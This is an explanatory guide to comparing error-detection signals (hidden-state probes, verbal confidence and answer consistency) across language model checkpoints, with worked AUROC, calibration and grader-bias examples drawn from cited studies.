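# How to compare error-detection signals across language model checkpoints

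## The three error signals and what changes between checkpoints

A language model's wrong answers to factual questions read as fluently as its correct ones, so researchers use error signals to tell them apart. An error signal is any score meant to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, or the reverse. Three kinds are in common use. A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct from the numbers the model computes internally. Verbal confidence is the confidence the model states when asked. Consistency is how much several of the model's answers to the same question agree in meaning.

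Developers save copies of a model during training, and some publish them. Researchers compare error signals across these copies, most often before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. They want to know whether that training makes errors easier or harder to catch, and which signal to rely on in the finished assistant. The comparison is difficult because the training also changes how often the model is right, how it phrases its answers and which questions it declines.

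### One question, three signals

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) asks six open models, among other questions, which country the city of Hungerford is in. The answer is England, though a weak model might well say "Hungary".

Start with the probe. As the network reads the question, each of its several dozen layers computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token. The state at one position can draw on all earlier positions, as Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, explains, so the state at the last token of the question can carry information about the whole of it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues recorded that state before the model had produced any answer, then let the model answer and graded the result. From thousands of such cases they computed the average state before a correct answer, μ₁, and the average state before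 a wrong one, μ₀. The difference w = μ₁ − μ₀ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a new question with state h gets the score

(h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where μ is the midpoint between the two averages.

Real states hold thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let μ₁ = (3, 1) and μ₀ = (1, 1), so that w = (2, 0) and μ = (2, 1). If the Hungerford question produces the state (2.5, 4), its score is 0.5, on the "correct" side of the midpoint. The 4 has no effect because correct and wrong answers do not differ on that coordinate. Other probes use logistic regression or read the state after the answer. Unlike the other two signals, all these probes need graded answers for training.

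For verbal confidence, the same researchers asked each model to forecast, before answering, how likely it was to answer the Hungerford question correctly, and to reply with a percentage only. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) instead asked for an answer and a probability in one reply, or an answer first and its probability in a second turn. It also let models choose from phrases running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and converted the phrases into numbers using a survey of 123 people. So "90%" can mean a 90% chance that the model will answer the Hungerford question correctly, or a 90% chance that its answer, "England", is correct.

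Consistency requires asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The problem is then to decide which answers agree. In Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the rule is two-way entailment: two answers belong to one group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together even though the words differ. The researchers drew ten answers per question and measured how widely these spread over the groups. The simplest version of their measure, for groups with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, is the entropy

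H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

H is 0 when all ten answers have the same meaning and 2.30 when all ten have different meanings. If seven of the Hungerford answers place it in Britain and three in Hungary, H is 0.61. But if four of those seven say "England" and three say "the United Kingdom", a strict reading of the rule makes three groups, because England implies the United Kingdom but not the reverse. H then rises to 1.09, although no answer has changed. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar case, where their method separated answers giving a full date from answers giving only the year.

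Entropy is high when answers disagree. To get a score that should be high for correct answers, researchers flip the sign of the entropy or use the share of answers in the largest group instead. Both scores measure only agreement, so a model that wrongly answers "Hungary" ten times out of ten gets the best possible score. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, calls such confident, repeated errors "entrenched" and points out that token probabilities miss them too.

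### Checkpoints and the stages of training

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in training. Here the word also covers models of different sizes in the same family, such as one with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and one with 32 billion. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers published the intermediate checkpoints and the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of training.

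Pre-training is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The network learns to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then in 100 billion more tokens chosen for mathematics, code and question answering, and finally in a smaller set with many long documents. Most of what the model can recall about Hungerford comes from this stage. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given only a question, it may answer it or write more quiz questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues put three solved examples before every question to reduce these formatting errors.

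Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three steps:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example dialogues. It teaches the model to answer when asked, and in what style and at what length.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) shows the model pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one.
- Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model write its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. For Olmo 3 many of the rewards come from automatic checks, for instance of a mathematical result. Older assistants relied on RL from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward follows human preferences.

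Researchers disagree about how deep these changes go. An influential view holds that post-training adds little knowledge and mostly changes how a model responds. Laubrock's results only partly fit that view. Six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether negated statements were true. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly from every model, but the answers of several base models did not reflect it. Post-training corrected those answers. On another task, telling AI-written German texts from human ones, post-training made the answers worse on average, while probes still separated the texts well. A model's answers and what a probe can read from the model may therefore change independently, which is a reason to measure both at each checkpoint.

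Many open models are released with a checkpoint from every training stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of dialects in post-training, lists four successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B: base, SFT, DPO and the final Instruct version. Olmo 3 branches from one base model into three lines: Think, which writes out its reasoning; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which skips SFT and DPO. Consecutive checkpoints on one line differ by a single stage, whereas Think and Instruct differ in the data and aims of every stage after the base model.

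### AUROC and calibration on 1,000 answers

Suppose one checkpoint answers 1,000 questions of the Hungerford kind, and one error signal gives each answer a high, middle or low score.

| Score | Correct | Wrong | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 475 | 25 | 500 | 95% |
| Middle | 180 | 120 | 300 | 60% |
| Low | 40 | 160 | 200 | 20% |
| All | 695 | 305 | 1,000 | 69.5% |

The model's accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly, is 69.5%, but this doesn't measure how good the signal is. The usual measure of the signal is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) explains AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5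 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to get higher confidence scores than correct ones.

With three score levels, you can do the sum by hand. There are 695 × 305 = 211,975 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

- The correct answer has the higher score in 475 × (120 + 160) = 133,000 pairs where it scored high, and in 180 × 160 = 28,800 where it scored middle. That makes 161,800.
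- The two tie in 475 × 25 + 180 × 120 + 40 × 160 = 39,875 pairs, which count as 19,937.5.
- In the remaining 10,300 pairs the wrong answer has the higher score, and these count nothing.

AUROC is (161,800 + 19,937.5) / 211,975 = 0.857.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration depends on their size. Of the answers to which a calibrated model gives 75% confidence, 75% should be correct. If the three levels in the table stand for stated confidences of 95%, 60% and 20%, the signal is perfectly calibrated. If the model instead gives 99%, 90% and 80% for the same answers, AUROC is still 0.857, but only a fifth of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Conversely, a model that gives 69.5% confidence every time is calibrated on these questions but has an AUROC of 0.5. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of confidence,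 would be zero. Tian and colleagues warn that ECE fails completely to capture how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A raw probe score like the 0.5 above is not a probability, so calibration doesn't apply until someone converts it into one.

After post-training, verbal confidence is often poorly calibrated and poor at ranking answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that RLHF-trained models state more excessive confidence than the same models before RLHF, which is a calibration failure. This need not hurt AUROC unless the stated numbers bunch together, as they do in small assistants. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites near-maximum confidence on more than 90% of items in models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. If 900 of the 1,000 answers above were in a single top class, most pairs would be ties, and AUROC could not exceed about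 0.66 even if the other 100 answers were all wrong.

### Did the signal improve, or did the order change?

A comparison of checkpoints can ask whether one signal got better from one checkpoint to the next. It can also ask whether the order of the signals changed, so that a different one is now best. People often run the two together, and the answers can differ even for one pair of models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested probes and verbal confidence, though not consistency, on Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B Instruct:

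| Questions | Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Probe | 0.732 | 0.880 |
| Cities | Verbal confidence | 0.500 | 0.694 |
| Simple arithmetic | Probe | 0.858 | 0.835 |
| Simple arithmetic | Verbal confidence | 0.623 | 0.913 |

On questions about cities, the probe and verbal confidence both have higher AUROCs in the larger model, and the probe has the higher AUROC of the two in both models. On arithmetic, the probe's AUROC is slightly lower in the larger model, while verbal confidence's rises by 0.29 and overtakes it. Whether the probe got worse and whether it is still the best signal therefore need separate answers.

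The usefulness of a single signal also depends on when it is read. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained one Qwen2.5 7B assistant further in three ways (RL, SFT and distillation from a larger model) on the same pool of mathematics problems, and computed confidence from next-token probabilities. Confidence read before the model began to reason predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.594 in the original and 0.320 in the RL version, which is worse than chance. But after the reasoning was complete, the RL version's confidence was the most useful of all. Keeping only its most confident tenth of solutions before a majority vote raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, while the same filter lowered accuracy in the SFT and distilled versions.

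Li, Du and colleagues held the starting model and the problems fixed, which is not possible in most comparisons. The two Llama models above differ in size and release, and only the larger carries the "Instruct" label, so they may differ in post-training too. Even neighbouring checkpoints of one model differ in several ways at once. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested OLMo 2 7B checkpoints on recalling information from the prompt. Between the base model and SFT, probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953, but recall failures also fell from 194 to 58 in 400. The study describes such contrasts as observational.

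A confound here is something that changes along with the checkpoint and moves the measured score without changing the signal under study. A confound that adds 0.05 to all three AUROCs makes every signal look better than it is but preserves their order, while one that adds 0.05 to a single AUROC may also make the order wrong. A confound can also make comparison impossible. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, planned to compare a 7-billion-parameter base model with its assistant version, but had to drop the comparison because the base model used essentially two of the five confidence labels it was offered, "certain" and "no idea".

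Comparisons between checkpoints have seven main confounds. The grader may judge one checkpoint's style of answer more leniently than another's. Post-training changes the format of answers and of stated confidence, and it can make sampled answers more alike. An assistant may decline questions that the base model attempts. The probes for two checkpoints may be trained on different numbers of correct and wrong examples. Accuracy also changes, which alters the mix of correct and wrong answers that a signal has to separate. The test questions may have been in a later checkpoint's training data.

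## Define the error that every signal must predict, and grade answers without bias

Computing an AUROC requires a score and a correctness label for every answer. If researchers test the three signals against different labels, or against labels that favour one signal, the AUROCs aren't comparable even at a single checkpoint. So researchers have to decide which error the signals should predict, and then how to grade the answers.

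### What a score can depend on

A probe on the last token of the Hungerford question gives the same score whether the model goes on to write "England" or "Hungary". Confidence requested afterwards can depend on the answer, because the answer is then part of the model's input. Each signal comes in variants that differ in this respect:

| Signal | Moment | Scores for different answers to one question |
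|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last question token | Before the answer | Same |
| Probe on the last answer token | After the answer | Can differ |
| Forecast of success, in percent | Before the answer | Same |
| Confidence in a given answer | After the answer | Can differ |
| Entropy over sampled answers | After several answers | Same |
| Share of samples that agree with this answer | After several answers | Can differ |

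If seven of ten sampled answers to the Hungerford question are "England" (correct) and three are "Hungary" (wrong), all ten get the same entropy. The share of agreeing samples is 0.7 for each "England" and 0.3 for each "Hungary", so ranking by this share puts the correct answers above the wrong ones. If the counts were reversed, it would put every wrong answer above every correct one.

An early reading may or may not handicap a probe, depending on how the model chooses its answer. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token, the question determines the answer, so a probe could in principle predict correctness perfectly. Under random sampling, the answer also depends on chance after the probe's reading. Suppose a checkpoint gets half of the questions right 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, and a perfect probe identifies which half each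 question belongs to. If we pair a random correct answer with a random wrong one, the correct answer comes from the easier half and the wrong one from the harder half in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs. In another 42%, both come from the same half, and these ties count as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70, and no score that depends only on the question can do better.

If a later checkpoint gets the two halves right 90% and 10% of the time, accuracy is still 50% and the probe sorts questions exactly as well as before, but its AUROC is 0.90. Post-training can cause this kind of change by making sampled answers more alike.

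The remedy is to fix one answer per question, normally the greedy one, label it once, and score every signal against that label. The extra samples then serve only to compute consistency. It also helps to read the probe and ask for confidence at the same moments, both before and after the answer. Comparing a probe on the question with confidence in a finished answer would confound the type of signal with the time it was measured. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided this by taking both readings before the answer.

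### Ranking questions and ranking answers

A signal may be good at telling which questions a model will get right and still be useless for choosing among its answers to one question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measure the two abilities separately. For answers to the same question they use

within-question AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen correct answer to that question and S⁻ the score of a randomly chosen wrong one. They compute this for each question that has both correct and wrong answers, then average over those questions. To compare questions they use a concordance index, or C-index:

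cross-question C-index = P(S̄₁ > S̄₂ | r₁ > r₂) + ½ P(S̄₁ = S̄₂ | r₁ > r₂).

Here S̄₁ and S̄₂ are the average scores of the answers to two questions, and r₁ and r₂ are the fractions of those answers that are correct. The C-index is the probability that the question the model answers correctly more often also has the higher average score. Ties again count as half.

Their two-question example shows how an ordinary AUROC can hide the difference. A model answers each question ten times. Nine answers to the first question are correct, and all ten get a score of 1. One answer to the second is correct, and all ten get a score of 0. Pooling the twenty answers gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in 9 × 9 = 81 pairs, and 18 pairs are ties, which count as half each, so the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.9. Every answer to the same question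 has the same score, so the within-question AUROC is 0.5.

In general, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = (N_same × A_same + N_diff × A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff).

N_same is the number of pairs whose two answers belong to the same question, and N_diff is the number whose answers belong to different questions. A_same and A_diff are the shares of each group that the score orders correctly. With many questions, N_diff is much larger than N_same. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, it made up 99% of the pairs on average. One of their scores had an A_same of 0.583, an A_diff of 0.801 and a pooled AUROC of 0.799.

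That score was the logit gap, the difference between the network's raw scores for the most probable and the twentieth most probable next token, averaged over the whole response. It is a token-probability measure and so none of the three signals compared here, but the two metrics apply to any score. The researchers tested it on five reasoning models with competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and 2025) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond):

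| Model | Within-question AUROC | Cross-question C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.758 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 |
| Gemma 4-26B-A4B | 0.568 | 0.732 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.668 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.740 |

The C-index was higher in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and token-probability measure tested, but the 95% interval for the difference lay above zero in only 34. Some of the advantage arises because the C-index includes questions that a model always or never gets right, which are easy to rank but which the within-question AUROC has to leave out. When the researchers kept only questions with both correct and wrong answers, the average C-index for the logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and the interval for the difference included zero. Ranking questions is probably easier than ranking answers to the same question, but by less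 than the table suggests.

The two kinds of information also appear at different points in a response. Scores from roughly the first 1,000 tokens ranked questions about as well as scores from longer stretches. Scores from short openings were almost useless for ranking answers to the same question, because the information needed for that was concentrated near the end. Even the tokens of the final answer gave a within-question AUROC of only 0.633 on average.

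A test with one answer per question has no same-question pairs. A high AUROC on such a test means that the signal can flag questions the model is likely to get wrong, but it is not evidence that the signal can pick the best of ten answers to one question. Testing that ability requires several graded answers per question and the within-question AUROC.

### Injected mistakes and wrong final answers

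"Error" can also mean either a mistake in the text the model is working from or a wrong final answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found that a signal for the first may be a poor predictor of the second. They generated 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps with worked solutions, then added 900 versions in which they planted a false result at one step and carried it forward. The false result was, for example, off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit.

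A linear probe then distinguished the corrupted solutions from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five set-ups (four models, one of them with and without extended reasoning). Its AUROCs were above 0.91 on kinds of mistake that were missing from its training data. Next, the researchers tested whether the same probe's score predicted failure among only the corrupted cases. They counted a case as a failure if the model's final answer was wrong with the planted mistake but right without it. The AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.53.

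This can happen when nearly every corrupted case gets a high score, whether or not the model recovers from the mistake, because the score then barely separates one corrupted case from another. The result also doesn't show that hidden states lack information about failure, since the researchers trained the probe on planted mistakes and never on failures. There were few failures to predict, because only problems the models solved in clean form could turn into failures, and without extended reasoning the models solved only 23 to 31% of the clean problems.

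Switching on extended reasoning in Qwen3-4B changed the detection AUROC by at most 0.004, while the model's accuracy on corrupted problems fell from 27.9% to 1.2%. Comparing the two modes by detection alone would miss this drop. Researchers who compare a probe with verbal confidence and consistency across checkpoints should therefore train and test the probe on the same event that those signals are tested on. For factual questions, that event is a wrong final answer.

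### Errors built on familiar associations

Even when all signals share that label, some wrong answers are much harder to detect than others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the wrong answers of two models into two types and gives an example of each. In the first type, the wrong answer is associated with the subject. Asked to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model may write "Chicago", because Obama and Chicago occur together in a great deal of text. In the second type, there is no such association, as when a model writes "Portland" for the little-known Brenda Johnston.

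To do so, they blocked the network's attention to the tokens that name the subject, here "Barack Obama", and measured how far the probabilities of the next token moved. If they moved by more than the average for the model's correct answers, the error counted as associated, otherwise as unassociated. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The researchers then tested detectors on a balanced set of correct answers and one type of error at a time:

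| Signal | Model | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the last token | Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Probability of the answer | Mistral-7B | 0.46 | 0.89 |

Consistency-based detectors also had trouble with associated errors. The study did not cover verbal confidence. Part of the contrast follows from how the researchers defined the error types. They count an error as unassociated when little information flows from the subject, and a probe on hidden states may well detect that. But the answer's probability shows the same gap, even though the definition doesn't use it.

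Since AUROC averages over wrong answers, it depends on the mix. If a share q of the errors is associated, then for a given score and a given set of correct answers

AUROC = q × AUROC(associated) + (1 − q) × AUROC(unassociated).

For LLaMA-3-8B, q is 1,406 / 8,787 = 16%, and the two probe results combine to 0.89. Cheang and colleagues also grouped the subjects by Wikipedia page views. Among the least popular subjects, almost all errors were unassociated, so the combined result would be 0.93. Among the most popular, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so the combined result would be 0.86. The same probe would therefore score lower on a test set with a larger share of popular subjects.

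Post-training can shift the mix as well. In another experiment the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then refused 82% of new questions of that type but only 28% of those with associated errors. Apply these rates to the counts above, and 43% of the remaining errors are associated. If the tuning left the probe's performance on each type alone, and the refusals of correct answers had nothing to do with the probe's scores, AUROC would fall from 0.89 to 0.83. (These figures are illustrative, because the 0.69 and 0.93 come from separate probes. A single probe trained on both types did worse on unassociated errors, at about 0.8.)

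Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting detection separately for the two types of error. However, the cut-off between the types depends on each model's own correct answers, so the same error could change type from one checkpoint to the next. Reporting AUROC separately for rare and popular subjects, as measured by page views, is cruder but steadier, because page views stay the same at every checkpoint. The mix of errors can shift whenever a checkpoint gets different questions wrong.

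### How a grader turns text into a label

Once the target is fixed, a person or program has to mark each answer correct or wrong. Test sets usually supply a short reference answer, and automatic graders compare the model's answer with it in one of three ways. Some count overlapping words, some turn both answers into lists of numbers and measure how close the lists are, and some use a second language model, called the judge, to check whether the two answers mean the same thing.

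ROUGE-L, a popular word-overlap measure, looks for the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Its precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and its recall is the length divided by the number of words in the reference. The F1 version combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Let the reference be "England":

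- The answer "England" has precision 1 and recall 1, so F1 is 1.
- "Hungerford is in England" has precision 1/4 and recall 1, so F1 is 0.4.
- "The town of Hungerford is in England" has precision 1/7 and recall 1, so F1 is 0.25.

Many studies count an answer as correct if its F1 score is at least 0.5. When the reference is one word, this threshold marks every correct answer of four or more words as wrong.

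This matters when comparing checkpoints because post-training tends to lengthen answers. A base model that sees solved examples with bare answers continues in the same form, while an assistant tends to write full sentences. Word-overlap graders suit bare answers better, since researchers originally used them for systems trained on the test set's own style of answer. A threshold that is about right for the base model can therefore be far off for the assistant.

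Some graders make the opposite error and mark correct short answers wrong. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in common implementations of two related measures. ROUGE-2 returns zero whenever the answer or the reference has fewer than two words, and BLEU does so whenever either has fewer than four. A base model's correct answer "England" would then count as wrong.

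### When the grader and a signal share a bias

A biased grader does the most harm when a signal shares its bias. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested this with seven graders (some at several thresholds), four question-answering datasets, four assistants of about 7 billion parameters and eight error signals. The signals included probes, semantic entropy and several measures based on token probabilities. Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the signals.

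To find out which graders to believe, the researchers had four people judge each of 450 answers against the reference. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The figures of Santilli and colleagues also include the rank correlation between each grader's marks and the length of the answer:

| Grader | Kappa with people | Correlation with length |
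|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.5 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 | −0.7 |
| SentenceBERT similarity, threshold 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 | −0.5 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore (a model trained for the task) | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 |
| Prompted judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 |

The human annotators agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.86, so the last two graders did about as well as another person would. ROUGE-L recall has no length bias, but a model can pass by listing several answers. For example, "England, Wales or Hungary" passes because it contains the reference answer.

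Several signals also depended on length. The probability of a whole answer is a product of token probabilities, each below 1, so it shrinks as the answer grows; its correlation with length was −0.9. A probe trained on ROUGE-L labels had a correlation of −0.7 with length, while one trained on the judge's labels had a correlation of 0.0. The first probe had apparently learned largely to recognise short answers, which would raise its score if ROUGE-L also graded the test answers. Answer length alone performed comparably to the real signals under the word-overlap and similarity graders, but ranked last under the judges.

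A small example shows how the ranking of two signals can flip between checkpoints. An assistant gives 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and half of each are long. The grader marks every long correct answer wrong. One signal is the shortness of the answer, which has a true AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. The other is unrelated to length and has a true AUROC of 0.75.

The grader now marks 50 answers correct, all of them short, and 150 wrong: 50 short wrong answers, 50 long wrong ones and 50 long correct ones. Each answer marked correct is shorter than 100 of those marked wrong and ties with the other 50, so shortness gets an AUROC of (100 + 25) / 150 = 0.83. The real signal scores 0.75 against the 100 answers that are wrong but only 0.50 against the 50 correct answers marked wrong, for a weighted average of 0.67. At the base checkpoint, where every answer is short, the same grader makes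 no mistakes, and shortness scores 0.50 while the real signal scores 0.75. Someone who trusted the grader would conclude that post-training had weakened the real signal and made shortness the better one.

Santilli and colleagues also prove more generally that the measured AUROC is too high if, among answers of equal true correctness, the grader is more likely to accept those with higher confidence scores, and too low if it favors those with lower scores. Length is the clearest source of this bias, but unusual words may also cause it by lowering both the model's confidence and the answer's overlap with the reference.

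Judges can also share a bias with a signal. The researchers suggest that a judge might respond to an answer's vocabulary or style, which could matter when the signal is verbal confidence, but they did not test this. The risk is more obvious when the same model is both the judge and part of the signal. So the judge should not be one of the checkpoints being compared, and it should receive only the answer, with any stated confidence removed.

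### What random grading errors do to AUROC

If the grader has no such bias and only makes random mistakes, they don't favour any signal, but they move every AUROC towards 0.5, and by much more at some accuracies than at others.

Let a be the share of answers marked correct that are really wrong, and b the share of answers marked wrong that are really correct. Let A be the true AUROC. Draw one answer marked correct and one marked wrong. There are four possibilities:

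- Both marks are right, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The first answer then has the higher score with probability A.
- Both answers are really wrong, with probability a(1 − b). Neither has an advantage, so the probability is 0.5.
- Both are really correct, with probability (1 − a)b. It is 0.5 again.
- Both marks are the wrong way round, with probability ab. The first answer then has the higher score with probability 1 − A.

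Adding these up gives

observed AUROC = A(1 − a)(1 − b) + 0.5[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] + (1 − A)ab,

which simplifies to

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (A − 0.5).

The four-part sum appears in the appendix of Santilli and colleagues' paper. If a and b both equal p, the result becomes A(1 − 2p) + p, the formula that Ielanskyi and colleagues derive for balanced classes.

The catch is that a and b are shares of the marked groups, and these depend on accuracy even when the grader doesn't change. Take 10,000 answers, a true AUROC of 0.80, and a grader that mislabels 3% of the correct answers and 3% of the wrong ones:

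| | 60% accuracy | 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correct | 5,940 | 9,230 |
| of these, really wrong | 120 | 15 |
| Marked wrong | 4,060 | 770 |
| of these, really correct | 180 | 285 |
| a | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| b | 4.4% | 37.0% |
| 1 − a − b | 0.935 | 0.628 |
| Observed AUROC | 0.78 | 0.69 |

At 95% accuracy, only 500 of the 10,000 answers are wrong, but the grader also marks 3% of the 9,500 correct answers as wrong, which adds 285. More than a third of the answers marked wrong are therefore correct. If the two columns are a base model and its assistant, the signal's score appears to drop by 0.09 even though neither the signal nor the grader has changed.

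An error rate of 3% is a modest assumption. If about half of the answers are correct, two people with a kappa of 0.85 disagree on 7.5% of them. If their mistakes are independent and equally frequent, each person is wrong about 4% of the time.

Random errors shrink all signals at one checkpoint by the same factor, which preserves their order but narrows the gaps between them. A true lead of 0.05 becomes 0.047 in the first column and 0.031 in the second, and smaller gaps are easier to lose in sampling noise.

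All of this assumes that the grader's mistakes are independent of the signal's score, both among the answers that are actually correct and among those that are actually wrong. Length bias violates this assumption, and difficulty might too. If correct answers to obscure questions are more likely both to get low confidence and to be misgraded, the mistakes raise AUROC and may cancel some of the shrinkage. The formula can't correct for this effect or estimate its size.

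### Several graders and a human audit

Where possible, it's best to choose questions whose answers can be graded without judgement. Unit tests for code and exact checks of a number leave little room for grading errors, although different signals may work best on these tasks than on factual questions.

When a single judge grades free-text answers, researchers can change how well an error signal appears to perform by choosing a different judge. In Ielanskyi and colleagues' question-answering tests, the probability of the least likely token ranked among the top three signals in 12.5% of cases by the average over their judges, but in 50% with the judge most favourable to it. The AUROC from a single judge had a standard deviation of up to 0.04. Averaging over about four different judges and prompts halved that spread, and using more than ten added little. Judging all their experiments cost about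 $40.

Taking a majority vote of the judges on each answer reduces grading errors. Ielanskyi and colleagues instead compute an AUROC for each judge and average the results, which makes the figure more stable but doesn't undo the shrinkage towards 0.5 that grading errors cause in each AUROC. If three judges had independent error rates of 3%, their majority would be wrong on only about 0.3% of answers, and the observed AUROC for a model with 95% accuracy would rise from 0.69 to 0.79. Real judges make some of the same mistakes, so the gain will be smaller. Answers on which the judges split are also worth reading, since the cause is sometimes a bad question or reference answer.

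Adding more judges won't catch a wrong reference answer if they all compare against it. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to ignore their own knowledge and judge only whether the two answers matched, so those annotators wouldn't have caught one either. A human audit should therefore include looking up the facts. It should also follow a written rule for borderline cases, such as whether "the United Kingdom" is a correct answer to the Hungerford question, and apply the same rule to every checkpoint.

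Auditing labels is most useful in the rarer class. At 95% accuracy, checking 200 of the answers marked correct would usually find no mistakes, since fewer than one in 500 is mislabeled. Checking 200 of the 770 marked wrong would find about 74 mistakes. This estimates b at 37%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 44%, and by the formula, the true AUROC is then between 0.77 and 0.84. Checking all 770 and correcting their labels would bring the measured AUROC back to almost exactly 0.80. For a weak checkpoint that gets 5% of the questions right, the answers marked correct are the rarer class, so auditing them is more useful.

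The auditors shouldn't know which checkpoint produced an answer or what scores it received. Their labels also allow a test of the independence assumption. Among the answers they labeled correct, the test compares the signal's scores for answers the grader accepted with its scores for answers the grader rejected. If the rejected answers have clearly lower scores or are much longer, the grader's errors are not random. The remedy is then to correct the labels or change the grader, because dividing by 1 − a − b would enlarge the bias.

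## Ask every checkpoint for answers and confidence in a comparable form

Even with correct labels, a comparison is unreliable if the prompt format suits one checkpoint better than another. Using the same text for both doesn't fix this, because a base model continues text while an assistant replies to messages.

### Why the same prompt isn't the same test

An assistant normally receives a question inside a chat template, a fixed layout of special markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Models learn to respond to these markers during post-training, which a base model hasn't had. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish.

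Many researchers therefore give each kind of model a different form of prompt. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), assistants get a direct question and base models get a statement to complete. In the Hungerford example, the assistant would get "Which country is Hungerford in?" and the base model would get "Hungerford is a town in". The incomplete statement also fixes where the answer starts, while a reply to the question may open with "Sure!" or background on the town.

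Base models often get a few solved examples as well (a few-shot prompt), and assistants often reason before they answer. *Mind the Gap* (2025) shows how much these choices matter for a single checkpoint. On MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.9% with a bare question, 65.8% with five examples and 70.1% with step-by-step reasoning. Its ECE was 0.5, 0.4 and 3.8 percentage points, respectively. If a base model gets the examples and its assistant gets the reasoning prompt, the prompts alone could raise accuracy by four points and ECE tenfold.

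Some assistants reason without being asked. When Ansari (2026) asked models for a random number in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Qwen3-0.6B assigned a probability of 0.99965 to a marker that opens a block of reasoning, and only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ to giving a number straight away. Ansari had to close the block in the template before measuring anything.

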